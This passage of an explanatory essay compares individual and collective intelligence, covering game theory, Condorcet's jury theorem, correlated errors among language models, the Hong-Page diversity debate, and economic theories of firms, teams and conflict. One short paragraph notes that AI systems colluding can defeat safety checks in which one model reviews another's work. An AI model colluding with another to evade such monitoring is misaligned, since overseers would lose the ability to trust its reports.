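# One Mind or Many: Collective and Individual Intelligence, and the Balance of Coordination and Conflict

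## What is being compared

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems or judge correctly, measured for the group as a whole. Individual intelligence is the same ability in a single agent, meaning anything that pursues goals by choosing actions, whether a person, an organisation or an AI system. Economists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have compared the two, though in very different cases (juries, firms, ant colonies, networks of machines) and not always with the same idea of what "better" means. The comparison now also matters in practice, because anyone with a hard task for an AI system can give it to one copy or spread it across a hundred.

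A comparison between the intelligence of one agent and that of a group has to name the task, because intelligence is not a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes general intelligence as the ability to use information to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. It argues that any single score has to weight those goals and environments, and that another weighting that is about as plausible will give a very different result. For example, a committee may catch budget errors that each member would have missed, but be very bad at steering a car.

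### One agent, a team, rivals

A surgeon is one agent. A surgical team (surgeon, anaesthetist, nurses) is multiple agents with one goal, to get the patient through the operation. Two rival hospitals are multiple agents with different goals. Each wants the city's patients, its donors and its best cardiologist, and what goes to one does not go to the other. Their goals still overlap, since neither wants an epidemic and both might gain from sharing an ambulance service.

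*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) counts agents as having one goal only if they have identical preferences over outcomes. Two rowers in the same boat meet this condition, or nearly do, but two runners who both want the gold medal do not, because only one of them can win it. Few human teams meet it completely, because members such as a surgeon who wants credit or a nurse who wants to go home may also have goals of their own.

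Designers of AI systems can come much closer, because they can give several agents exactly the same objective. Usually a single principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for) sends out several agents at once. The principal may need parts of the job done at the same time in different places, have a job too complicated for one agent, or want a spare in case one fails. When agents act for different principals, their goals diverge again, however loyal the agents are. Two negotiators who serve their own hospitals faithfully will still bid against each other for the same cardiologist.

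### One or many of what?

The answer to "one or many?" also depends on what one counts. The surgeon's brain has billions of neurons working in parallel, so at the level of computing parts the surgeon is already many. But the surgeon has one point of view and, for the length of the operation, one goal. The team has several brains and several points of view, since the anaesthetist watches the blood pressure while the surgeon looks at the wound, and still one goal. The two hospitals have thousands of brains, thousands of points of view and at least two goals. (Whether a hospital can itself believe or want anything, over and above its staff, is a question about group agency on which philosophers disagree.)

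Points of view and goals vary independently. Epistemic diversity is difference among agents in evidence, methods or assumptions. Two doctors can disagree about a diagnosis while both want the patient to get well. Conversely, two art dealers with the same training and information may agree on everything about a painting, yet have conflicting goals because each wants to own it.

### AI agents and AI teams

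A large language model is a program that takes a text, calculates how likely each possible next word or word-fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. By itself it only produces text. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an AI agent as software that is built around one or more models and takes actions in an environment. The programs that carry out these actions, such as fetching a web page or clicking a button, are called "tools". A typical agent runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the software performs it, and the result is added to the model's text. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it.

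Whether an AI system can act in the world is therefore separate from whether it consists of many agents, though official definitions have mixed up the two. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Commission for defining "agentic" AI as a set of agents under common direction. A single model running in a loop with access to a bank account can do a lot of damage, while a dozen models that only send each other messages may have very little power.

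A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents that act in a shared setting or exchange messages. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares a team of such agents to a network of computers working on one job. Each agent sees only part of the whole, the text in its own local context. The agents work at the same time and learn about each other's progress through messages, and any of them can make a mistake or stall.

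Agents in a team can be connected in different ways. Some send each other messages, usually in ordinary language, which can be misunderstood. Some work on shared files, as programmers do, where one agent may overwrite another's changes or build on an outdated version. Others work under an orchestrator, an AI agent that divides the task among them and combines the results. An orchestrator reduces the number of messages and can make sure that only one agent changes a file at a time, but a single slow member can then hold up everyone. Agents that pick their own tasks avoid this delay, but they exchange more messages and clash more often. The time, messages and errors involved in fitting actions together are called the coordination cost, which arises even when all the members of a team want the same thing.

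AI agents are harder to count than people. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection, and ask whether the copies are one agent or seventeen. Counting the hardware doesn't settle the question. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) note in *Where is the Mind?* that one conversation with a language model may pass through servers in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip may handle many conversations at once. They consider several other candidates for the mind, if there is one: the model itself, the model as it runs in one conversation, and the persona, or the character the model takes on. They think the strongest candidates are the model in one conversation and two others that involve the persona.

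Arbel and colleagues want an answer that courts could use, and they count agents by their goals. In their example, nobody can tell the identical twins Anna and Betty apart, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both are content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to whatever Betty did, and the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes measuring the total amount of computation instead of counting individuals, but someone then has to decide what a given quantity of computation amounts to.

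### Faster, better or more numerous

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could far exceed human intellect. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields. Its builders can improve it by adding members or organising them better.

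*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, illustrates his three forms of superintelligence with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The guide also notes that "speed" and "quality" describe what a system can do, while "collective" describes how it is put together, and that a collective may be a means to either of the others.

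Bostrom thought that each form would be especially good at different tasks, although any of them could eventually build the others. The clearest contrast is between speed and numbers. A collective needs a task that it can split into parts, it needs more communication, and it cannot finish any single part as quickly as a fast individual could. Someone who thinks ten times faster should find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side will find it only a little sooner than one. The guide infers that a comparable speed intelligence could do anything a collective can, at least as well. Although groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches, the guide argues that one fast system could try varied approaches one after another. This depends largely on whether a single mind would vary its approach that much or keep making the same mistake.

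### A little game theory

Speed and numbers matter when the problem is a difficult task, but other agents are a different sort of problem because they react. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry contrasts kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it, since only the person can plan to get out of the way. Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each agent's best action depends on what the others will do.

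A payoff is a number that records how an agent ranks an outcome. It need not be money or reflect selfish aims. An equilibrium (or Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of choices, one for each agent, in which no agent could get a higher payoff by changing only its own choice. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right.

An equilibrium is not necessarily good. Sometimes every agent would prefer another outcome, but none can reach it alone. Economists say an outcome lies on the Pareto frontier when no agent can gain unless another loses.

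The prisoner's dilemma shows how a group can miss an outcome that all its members would prefer. The name comes from a story about two arrested robbers. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) entry has a version with caps. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one; Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each must decide, without a binding agreement, whether to keep the cap or give it to the other. For illustration, each values their own cap at 1, the other's at 2, both at 3 and neither at 0.

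| | Rose keeps her cap | Rose gives her cap |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill keeps his cap** | Bill 1, Rose 1 | Bill 3, Rose 0 |
| **Bill gives his cap** | Bill 0, Rose 3 | Bill 2, Rose 2 |

If Rose keeps her cap, Bill gets 1 by keeping his and 0 by giving it. If Rose gives hers, Bill gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. So Bill keeps his cap either way, Rose reasons the same way, and they finish with 1 each when they could have had 2 each. Neither has made a mistake, and being cleverer would not change Bill's payoffs. A single agent that controlled both caps and cared equally about both owners would swap them.

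The same reasoning can spread through a crowd. In the *Game Theory* entry, a soldier reflects that he is unlikely to decide the battle, while staying may get him killed. If every soldier thinks this way, the army runs before the enemy attacks, even if all of them are brave and would have preferred to stand and fight together.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Coordination means fitting agents' actions together so that the joint result is better than separate action would give. Miscoordination occurs when agents who want the same outcome fail to do this. For example, half the drivers keep left and half keep right, or two nurses each assume that the other has given the injection. Hammond and colleagues point out that where agents share a goal and can talk, one of them can announce what it will do and the rest can adjust, since nobody has a reason to lie or deviate. Coordination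 is harder when a decision takes a split second, or when nobody has realised that there is anything to agree on.

Conflict is costly action that agents take against each other because they want different outcomes, such as a lawsuit between the two hospitals or a war between two states. An announcement helps much less here, because Rose can promise to hand over her cap and still do better by keeping it. Hammond and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any outcome off the Pareto frontier among agents whose goals partly differ. By their definition, fishermen who empty a shared lake are in conflict even if they are never hostile to each other.

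Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms those they should serve or compete for. For example, hospitals that secretly agree to raise their prices are coordinating well, but at their patients' expense. Collusion is also a concern for safety methods that use one AI system to check another's work, since the check fails if the two collude.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as AI agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They do not expect the same improvement in conflict and collusion, because these problems come from the agents' goals, and greater ability may make them worse.

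### Better at what, safer for whom, worth how much

"Is one better than many?" can mean at least three things. The first is which arrangement solves problems better, judged by how often it gets the right answer, how quickly, and with how few resources. The second is which is safer, meaning less likely to cause serious harm and easier to stop if it starts to. The third is which is worth more in itself, apart from anything it produces.

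An argument can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another. The price-fixing hospitals are very good at solving problems if the goal is to make money. A second surgeon who checks every step may slow the operation but prevent a fatal error. Bostrom's three forms rank systems by what they can do, and the most capable system could still be dangerous. In politics, many people value governing themselves and would do so even if a single ruler made better decisions. This is part of why people disagree about a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top.

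The problem of counting also arises for value in itself, and the right count there may differ from the one that safety needs. Beckmann and Butlin point out that nobody can work out whether language models deserve protection without first identifying the entities that might have interests. Arbel and colleagues count by goals, so their count does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. A court that wants to deter the seventeen copies might reasonably treat them as one agent because they share a goal, while someone concerned for their welfare might have to count seventeen.

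## Theorems on whether groups judge better than individuals

Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in France in 1785, is the classic mathematical argument that a group can judge better than its members. It concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, where one of the options is correct. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the voters are independent, meaning that whether one voter is right gives no clue about the others. Under these assumptions a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows. (The number of voters has to be odd, to avoid ties.)

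Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time. With three voters, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is right in both cases, so its chance is 0.648, or about 65%. The same calculation for larger groups, and for voters who are right only 40% of the time, gives these results:

| Each voter's chance of being right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
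|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

The votes behave like tosses of a coin that lands on the correct answer 60% of the time. In three tosses, wrong answers can easily outnumber correct ones, but in 101 tosses the share of correct answers is usually close to 60%, so the majority is usually right. If each vote is more likely to be wrong than right, a jury of one is best, because adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

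Adding members who are better than chance can still make a group less accurate. If a doctor who is right 90% of the time decides by majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the group will be right only 79% of the time, because the colleagues sometimes outvote the doctor when the doctor is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes unequal competence as the main threat to the claim that larger groups are more reliable. A group can follow its best member instead of voting, but often nobody knows who that is.

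### Voters who make the same mistakes

The assumption of independence is hard to satisfy. A secret ballot stops jurors from copying each other, but they have all heard the same witnesses, and if a witness lies convincingly, the jurors will tend to make the same mistake.

For example, suppose that each voter is right 70% of the time on easy questions, which make up three quarters of the total, and 30% of the time on misleading ones, which make up the rest. Each voter is then right 60% of the time overall. In a large group, the majority will get nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. A majority vote is right 64% of the time with three voters, 71% with eleven, and 75% with a hundred and one. No larger group can do better than 75%. A version of the jury theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows that when competence varies in this way,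 larger groups are still more reliable, but only up to a limit, which is roughly how often the evidence favors the right answer.

For numerical estimates, such as the weight of an ox, there is a simple formula. Let s² be the variance of one person's error (the average squared distance from the mean error), and let r be the correlation between two people's errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. When n people's errors are added up, the variance of the total has n terms of s², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

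s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The second part shrinks as the group grows, but the first part stays at s²r. If r is 0, going from a hundred people to ten thousand reduces the variance a hundredfold. If r is 0.3, the variance falls only about 2%, from 0.307s² to 0.30007s². A group of n people with correlated errors does as well as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. This number never exceeds 1/r, which is about 3.3 when r is 0.3.

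The formula only covers errors that vary. If everyone overestimates every ox by 50 kilos, the average will be 50 kilos too high, however many people guess.

### Copies of one AI model

Language models generate words partly at random, so one model can give different answers to the same question. Self-consistency means sampling several answers and taking the most common one. This resembles a jury vote, but all the answers come from a single model with the same training, so they can share the same errors.

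Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave fifteen models hundreds of questions that call for rough estimates of quantities, and collected about 350 answers from each model to each question. On any one question, the answers from copies of the same model scattered independently around a common value, but that value was often wrong, so the copies shared its error. Across questions, the errors of two copies had a correlation of 0.906, which made thirty copies equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimators. Averaging thirty answers typically reduced the error by 1.7%. If the answers had scattered around the true value, averaging would have reduced it by 74–79%.

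These models were small and had their extended-reasoning modes switched off, and the exact figure depends on the questions. On a set of just fifteen questions about how many objects fit in a container, the correlation was 0.733, but even then thirty copies were equivalent to only about 1.3 independent ones.

Something similar happens with votes. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek were each right about 60% of the time when predicting stocks, as in the example above. If their errors had been independent, their majority would have been right 64.9% of the time. Because their errors had a correlation of 0.96, it was right 59.9% of the time.

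Voting among copies of a model can still help. If the model usually gets a question right but sometimes makes an arithmetic mistake, the most common answer will usually be correct. But if a misconception leads the model to give the same wrong answer most of the time, voting makes that answer even more likely to be chosen.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.591 between different models, so thirty of them are worth about 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more errors in common.

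Correlation also changes what agreement and disagreement mean. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that if twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but at least two of them will dissent in about 61% of cases. So some disagreement is normal in a good panel. Unanimity, on the other hand, can be misleading. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. (Kohli counted an answer as right if most of a hundred people had given it, so some of the shared errors may be cases where the models read a sentence differently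 from most people.)

### The crowd and its average member

The squared error of a crowd's average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance. Unlike some other results about crowds, this one requires no assumptions about independence or competence. Suppose three people guess 6, 10 and 17 for a number whose true value is 10. Their average guess is 11, so the crowd's squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 16, 0 and 49, with an average of 21⅔. The squared distances of the guesses from 11 are 25, 1 and 36, so the variance is 20⅔, and 21⅔ − 20⅔ = 1.

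This is always true:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses

The identity follows from splitting each person's error into two parts. If t is the true value, c the crowd's average and g one person's guess, then g − t = (g − c) + (c − t). Squaring this gives (g − c)² + (c − t)² + 2(g − c)(c − t). The last term averages to zero over all the guesses, because the differences above and below c cancel out. The average individual squared error therefore equals the variance plus the crowd's squared error, and subtracting the variance from both sides gives the identity.

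Since a variance cannot be negative, the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members. The crowd can still be less accurate than its best member, as it was in the example, where the person who guessed 10 was exactly right.

The economist Scott Page calls this identity the diversity prediction theorem. The variance is subtracted from the average individual squared error, but making a group more diverse can raise that error by more than it raises the variance, which makes the crowd less accurate. If the person who guessed 17 had guessed 23 instead, the variance would have risen from 20⅔ to 52⅔. The average individual squared error would have risen even more, to 61⅔, so the crowd's squared error would have gone from 1 to 9. Diversity helps when the guesses miss on opposite sides of the truth, so that the errors cancel. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors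 and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, also objects that ability and diversity play different roles in the identity and accuses Page of a basic mathematical error in using it to argue for diversity.

### Diverse problem-solvers against able ones

Voting and averaging combine finished answers, but people who work together can also improve each other's unfinished ones. In *Making the Difference*, Page argues that the gains in problem-solving come from these improvements, because tools can do more in combination than separately.

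Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, tested this in a simulation. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. A problem-solver has three jumps, such as 1, 4 and 11 steps clockwise, and moves whenever one leads to a higher value. When none does, the solver is stuck. In a group, the next solver starts where the last one got stuck, and the group stops when nobody can find an improvement.

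Hong and Page ranked all possible solvers by how well they did alone. With jumps of up to 12 steps, a group of the ten best reached an average value of 92.56, while a group of ten random solvers reached 94.53. With jumps of up to 20 steps, the gap was larger, 93.52 against 96.08. The best solvers tended to have similar jumps, so they often got stuck in the same places. In groups of twenty, the random solvers still did better, but by less than one point.

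They also proved a theorem with four assumptions: solvers never make a solution worse, no solver always finds the best solution, every solution except the best one can be improved by some solver, and one solver is better on average than all the others. Under these assumptions, there are group sizes for which a random group will beat a group of the best individuals from a larger random pool.

Romaniega has a small example that meets the assumptions. There are four designs for a machine, a, b, c and d, with values of ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. Of three engineers, Ines can improve a to b and c to d, Karl can only improve b to c, and Lena can only improve a to b. Averaged over the four starting points, Ines scores 0.75 and the other two score about 0.69. Starting from a, a team of identical copies of Ines gets no further than b. A team of all three engineers reaches d, because Ines turns a into b, Karl turns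 b into c, and Ines turns c into d. But the diverse team needs Ines, its most able member, because Karl and Lena alone would never get past c.

In the proof, the random group is so large that it almost certainly contains every type of solver, so it always finds the best solution. The best individuals come from a pool so much larger that they are all copies of the single best solver, and they all get stuck where that solver does.

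### Thompson's objection and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both the theorem and the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She showed that the theorem is false as stated, because two solutions might have the same value. One solver can then move the group from the first to the second and another can move it back, without either improving anything. Assuming that no two solutions have the same value easily fixes the problem.

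Thompson's more serious complaint is that the corrected theorem is trivial. Its assumptions already imply that all the solvers together always succeed and that the best one alone sometimes fails. To compare two groups of the same size, Hong and Page need unlimited copies of each solver. Thompson illustrates this with six solvers and a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six solvers. Ten thousand throws will include the best solver more than fifty times, so "the best fifty" are fifty copies of the same solver. An employer hiring fifty people from a pool of applicants cannot hire the same person fifty times, and would not want to.

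Thompson thinks the simulation shows the benefits of randomness. She built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the typical random group. She also points out that the obvious best method for the problem is to check all 2,000 points.

Kuehn defended the theorem in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), calling her criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to its validity, though he thought her discussion of randomness was valuable. The philosopher Daniel Singer also defended it in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), arguing that diversity does explain the result and that the dispute shows a need for better ways to measure diversity. Hong and Page's measure compares jumps position by position, so it oddly counts a solver with the jumps 5, 6 and 9 as completely different from one with 9, 5 and 6, although they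 have the same three jumps.

Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, looked at which jumps the groups had. With jumps of up to 12 steps, nearly half of the random groups of ten had all twelve, and only 13% were missing more than two. So the random groups won because their members could together try almost every jump. This supports Singer's view that differences between the members matter, but makes the result less surprising.

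Reijula and Kuorikoski accept the proof but consider the result weak, because it shows only that some suitable group sizes exist and gives no guidance about any real group. They also point out that expertise is nearly useless on a circle of random values, since there is no pattern for an expert to learn. When they added a regular "staircase" of rising values that solvers could climb with the right jumps, groups of the best solvers usually beat the random groups. Random groups did slightly better only when the groups were large and the staircase needed many different jumps. Romaniega proved an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity", for a similar model without copies and with assumptions he considers more realistic.

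A new member helps a group if they can make progress where the others are stuck, and someone with a lower individual score may do this better than another expert similar to those already in the group. Whether this outweighs the loss of ability depends on the problem, the size of the group and how similar the experts are, so the general claim that diversity beats ability is too strong.

### The argument for diverse AI teams

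Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) apply these ideas to AI in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*. They argue that AI companies put too much effort into building a single, ever more capable model, and that deep scientific breakthroughs are more likely to come from teams of AI agents that think differently. Their reasons are that diverse teams search more widely, take longer to settle on an answer, and can divide conflicting aims among their members.

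The first reason relies on Hong and Page's theorem. Hard problems have many promising approaches that fail, and one model may find a way forward where another is stuck. Singer and Garzino Demo's example is the structure of DNA, where Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data gave Watson and Crick the constraints they needed for their model. They also write that diverse groups "can be expected to outperform" groups of experts, but the theorem shows only that a diverse group can do so under special conditions.

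Another gap between Hong and Page's theorem and scientific research is that the theorem assumes all solvers know at once whether a new solution is better. That assumption is realistic for a computer program that has to pass a test, but much less so for a new theory of consciousness. Without such a test, a group may find the right answer and fail to recognise it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to fifteen models, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

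The second reason is that a group can agree too soon. For decades most doctors thought that stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, partly because an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept working on the bacterial theory, which turned out to be correct.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this kind of problem in 2007 and 2010. In his basic model, scientists choose between a familiar treatment and a new one, without knowing that the new one is slightly better. Each scientist uses the treatment that currently looks better, and learns from their own results and their contacts' results. If everyone sees all the results, a run of bad luck with the new treatment can make them all give it up, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If the scientists have fewer contacts, some never see the bad results and keep using the new treatment.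 Zollman's less connected communities found the better treatment more often, but they took longer.

The benefit depends on the two treatments being hard to tell apart. If the new one were much better, a few trials would show it, and fast communication would do little harm. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* notes that models of scientific communities also simplify by assuming that scientists with the same evidence always agree on how good each approach is, while real scientists may disagree even then.

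More importantly, Zollman's scientists make the mistake because each of them always uses the treatment that currently looks best. A research director who understood the problem could tell a tenth of them to keep testing the new treatment, and everyone could still share their results. So delayed consensus is a reason to keep several approaches going, but this does not require several independent minds, since one agent with a good plan could also do it.

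The third reason is that accuracy and boldness conflict. Careful researchers stay close to the evidence and miss daring ideas, while daring researchers are often wrong, but a community can include both. Singer and Garzino Demo mention the Wright brothers, who pursued powered flight while more cautious people worked on other things. This argument is good for people, who cannot easily change their temperament, but weaker for a language model, which can generate wild ideas under one set of instructions and criticise them under another.

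All their historical examples also compare human communities with human individuals. A community has more brains, more time and more money than any one of its members, so it is hard to tell how much of its success comes from diversity. No single mind in history has had the resources of a whole scientific field, but the builders of a superintelligence hope to make one that does.

Singer and Garzino Demo also think that AI teams will avoid most of the problems that diversity causes in human teams, such as personal tensions, and that the remaining drawback, extra computation, will often be negligible. AI agents may well not resent each other, but coordinating them still takes work.

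### Could one strong model supply the diversity?

Singer and Garzino Demo discuss three ways to make AI agents differ. The agents can be copies of one model with more randomness in their word choice, copies with different instructions (for example, to reason as an economist or as a political theorist), or different models with different training data or internal designs. They believe that different instructions can provide some of the benefits of real diversity. But they say it is "not good enough" for one model to play its own critic, because if the model has a gap in its knowledge of chemistry, its critics will have the same gap.

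Both claims can be true, because searching for an answer and judging one are different tasks. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a certain proof on each attempt. A hundred independent attempts give it a 63% chance of finding the proof, and a computer can check which attempt worked. Random variation between one model's attempts is enough here, and telling the copies to try different approaches may help further. But if the model lacks an idea that the proof needs, its chance on each attempt may be close to zero, and running a hundred copies will hardly help.

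Judging is harder for a group made up of copies of one model, because the copies share their misconceptions. When Fortuna and Bertalanič made their models' answers more random, the teams' error changed by at most about 1%. Giving each copy different instructions seemed to help a little, but the effect was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of things they had tried.

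So a single strong model could supply much of the wide search and most of the division between bold and careful work, if something reliable can check the results. It is much less able to supply an independent second opinion. Singer and Garzino Demo are right to want models that differ more deeply for that purpose, but current models share many errors, even when different companies made them. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced errors by 6.6% compared with teams of copies, but no mixture was better than the most accurate model.

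Averaging a weaker model's estimates with a stronger one's helps only if their errors are different enough, and the larger the gap in accuracy, the less correlated the errors have to be. Suppose that neither model's estimates are too high or too low on average, and that the weaker model's typical error is twice as large as the stronger one's. Then giving the weaker model some weight in the average improves the result only if the correlation between their errors is below one half. If its typical error is three times as large, the correlation has to be below one third.

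## Economic theory of coordination costs and conflict

The jury theorems and averaging formulas assume that adding members takes no extra work. In a real group, somebody has to explain the job to each new member, answer questions and repair the damage when two people do the same task. If the members also want different things, they may fight. Groups whose members share a goal are a simpler starting point, because nobody has a reason to lie.

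### Knowledge that no single mind has

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that no one person, however clever, could direct a whole economy, even if everyone agreed on its goal, because nobody can collect all the information. Hayek was replying to the economist Oskar Lange, who had defended a form of socialist planning. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place. A foreman knows that a machine is idle, and a shipper knows that a steamer is about to leave half empty. A planner who relies on statistics loses such details, because statisticians lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter for the decision.

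Hayek therefore wanted the person on the spot to decide. That person knows little about the rest of the economy, but can learn enough from prices. Suppose tin becomes scarce because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, and people who use tin switch to other materials without knowing why it rose. The extra demand raises the prices of those materials, so their users economise too.

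Hayek admitted that a single mind with all the information could in theory have found the same solution. His argument is about where the information is, so making the planner more intelligent would not by itself answer it. Cheap sensors and computers might answer part of it, since a machine that can read ten million separate reports does not need statistics that lump them together. But the machine would still have to wait for the reports and depend on the senders' honesty.

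### Why firms exist

*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that companies exist, even though prices coordinate people well, because using markets is costly. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each transaction, and they often don't know in advance exactly what they will need. An employment contract replaces many such contracts with one that leaves the details open. The worker agrees to follow orders within certain limits, so people inside a company change departments because a manager tells them to, regardless of what has happened to wages.

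Coase argued that a single giant company does not produce everything because organising also becomes more expensive as a company grows. The manager has more to arrange, makes more mistakes about where people and machines would be most useful, and oversees activities that are further apart and less alike. A company therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying on the market or leaving the work to another company.

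Technology can move this boundary either way. Coase expected the telephone to make companies larger by making it easier to manage people at a distance. He added in a footnote that it would make them smaller if it reduced the cost of using markets more than the cost of managing. The same applies to AI agents. If they are cheap to supervise, one company can run more of them, but if they are also good at finding suppliers and negotiating contracts, there is less reason to keep all the work in one company.

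### Teams and their messages

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied the problem on a smaller scale in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). They defined a team as a group whose members share one goal but have different information and make different decisions. They asked what each member should know and how each should act on it, and they measured the value of a message by how much it improves the team's expected result.

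Suppose Ann and Ben sell for the same workshop in different towns. On any day, each has a 50% chance of finding a customer. One order earns the workshop 10, but a second order on the same day requires expensive overtime, so two orders lose 6. If both accept every order, the workshop earns 10 half of the time and loses 6 a quarter of the time, an average of 3.5. If Ben never accepts an order, the workshop earns 10 whenever Ann finds a customer, an average of 5. If they phone each other first and accept only one order between them, the workshop earns 10 on three days out of four, an average of 7.5.

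The phone call is therefore worth 2.5 a day. If it costs more than that, the team does best to leave Ben idle, even though he is as able as Ann and wants the same thing.

The number of possible links between members grows faster than the team. In a group of n equals, each member can talk to n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1)/2 links once each pair is counted only once. In a hierarchy, everyone except the person at the top needs a link only to their boss, which makes n − 1 links.

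| Members | Links among equals | Links in a hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 |

The hierarchy needs fewer messages but loses information. A boss with 99 subordinates cannot take in everything they know, so the subordinates have to summarise, and they leave out the kind of local detail that Hayek had in mind. With several layers of managers, each boss has fewer reports to read, but more people summarise each report on its way up. If each summary keeps 90% of what matters, three summaries in a row keep about 73%. News also takes longer to travel from one worker to another, and a mistake at the top affects everyone.

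Coordinating through prices also takes few links, since everyone can look at the same price, and it doesn't require a boss. But a price contains very little information. People can learn from it that tin is scarce, but not that two programmers are about to rewrite the same file.

### Why fight when you could make a deal?

Better communication is not enough to coordinate agents whose goals differ. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the source of a standard model of conflict, Fearon asked why states go to war when both sides suffer losses that a deal could avoid. The same question applies to lawsuits and strikes.

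Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning the whole prize, and fighting costs each side 10. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a fight, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A will therefore prefer any share above 50 to fighting. B will prefer any share above 30, which leaves up to 70 for A. So any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both sides than a fight.

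This range is 20 wide, which equals the two sides' combined cost of fighting. If A wins with probability p and the costs are a for A and b for B, the range for A's share runs from 100p − a to 100p + b. A stronger A gets a better deal, but both sides still have a reason to make one. If they dislike risk, the range is wider, because a deal avoids the gamble of fighting.

The range can vanish if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each believes it has a 75% chance, each expects 75 − 10 = 65 from fighting. They would need 130 between them to settle, but there is only 100 to share. The range survives a little overconfidence because fighting is costly. In this example, it vanishes only when the two estimates add up to more than 120%.

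### Secrets and bluffs

If both sides think they have a 75% chance of winning, at least one of them is wrong, and both would gain from finding out before they fight. Fearon argues that fully rational opponents would agree about their chances if they had the same information. They often don't share what they know, because each side also wants a good deal and may get one by bluffing.

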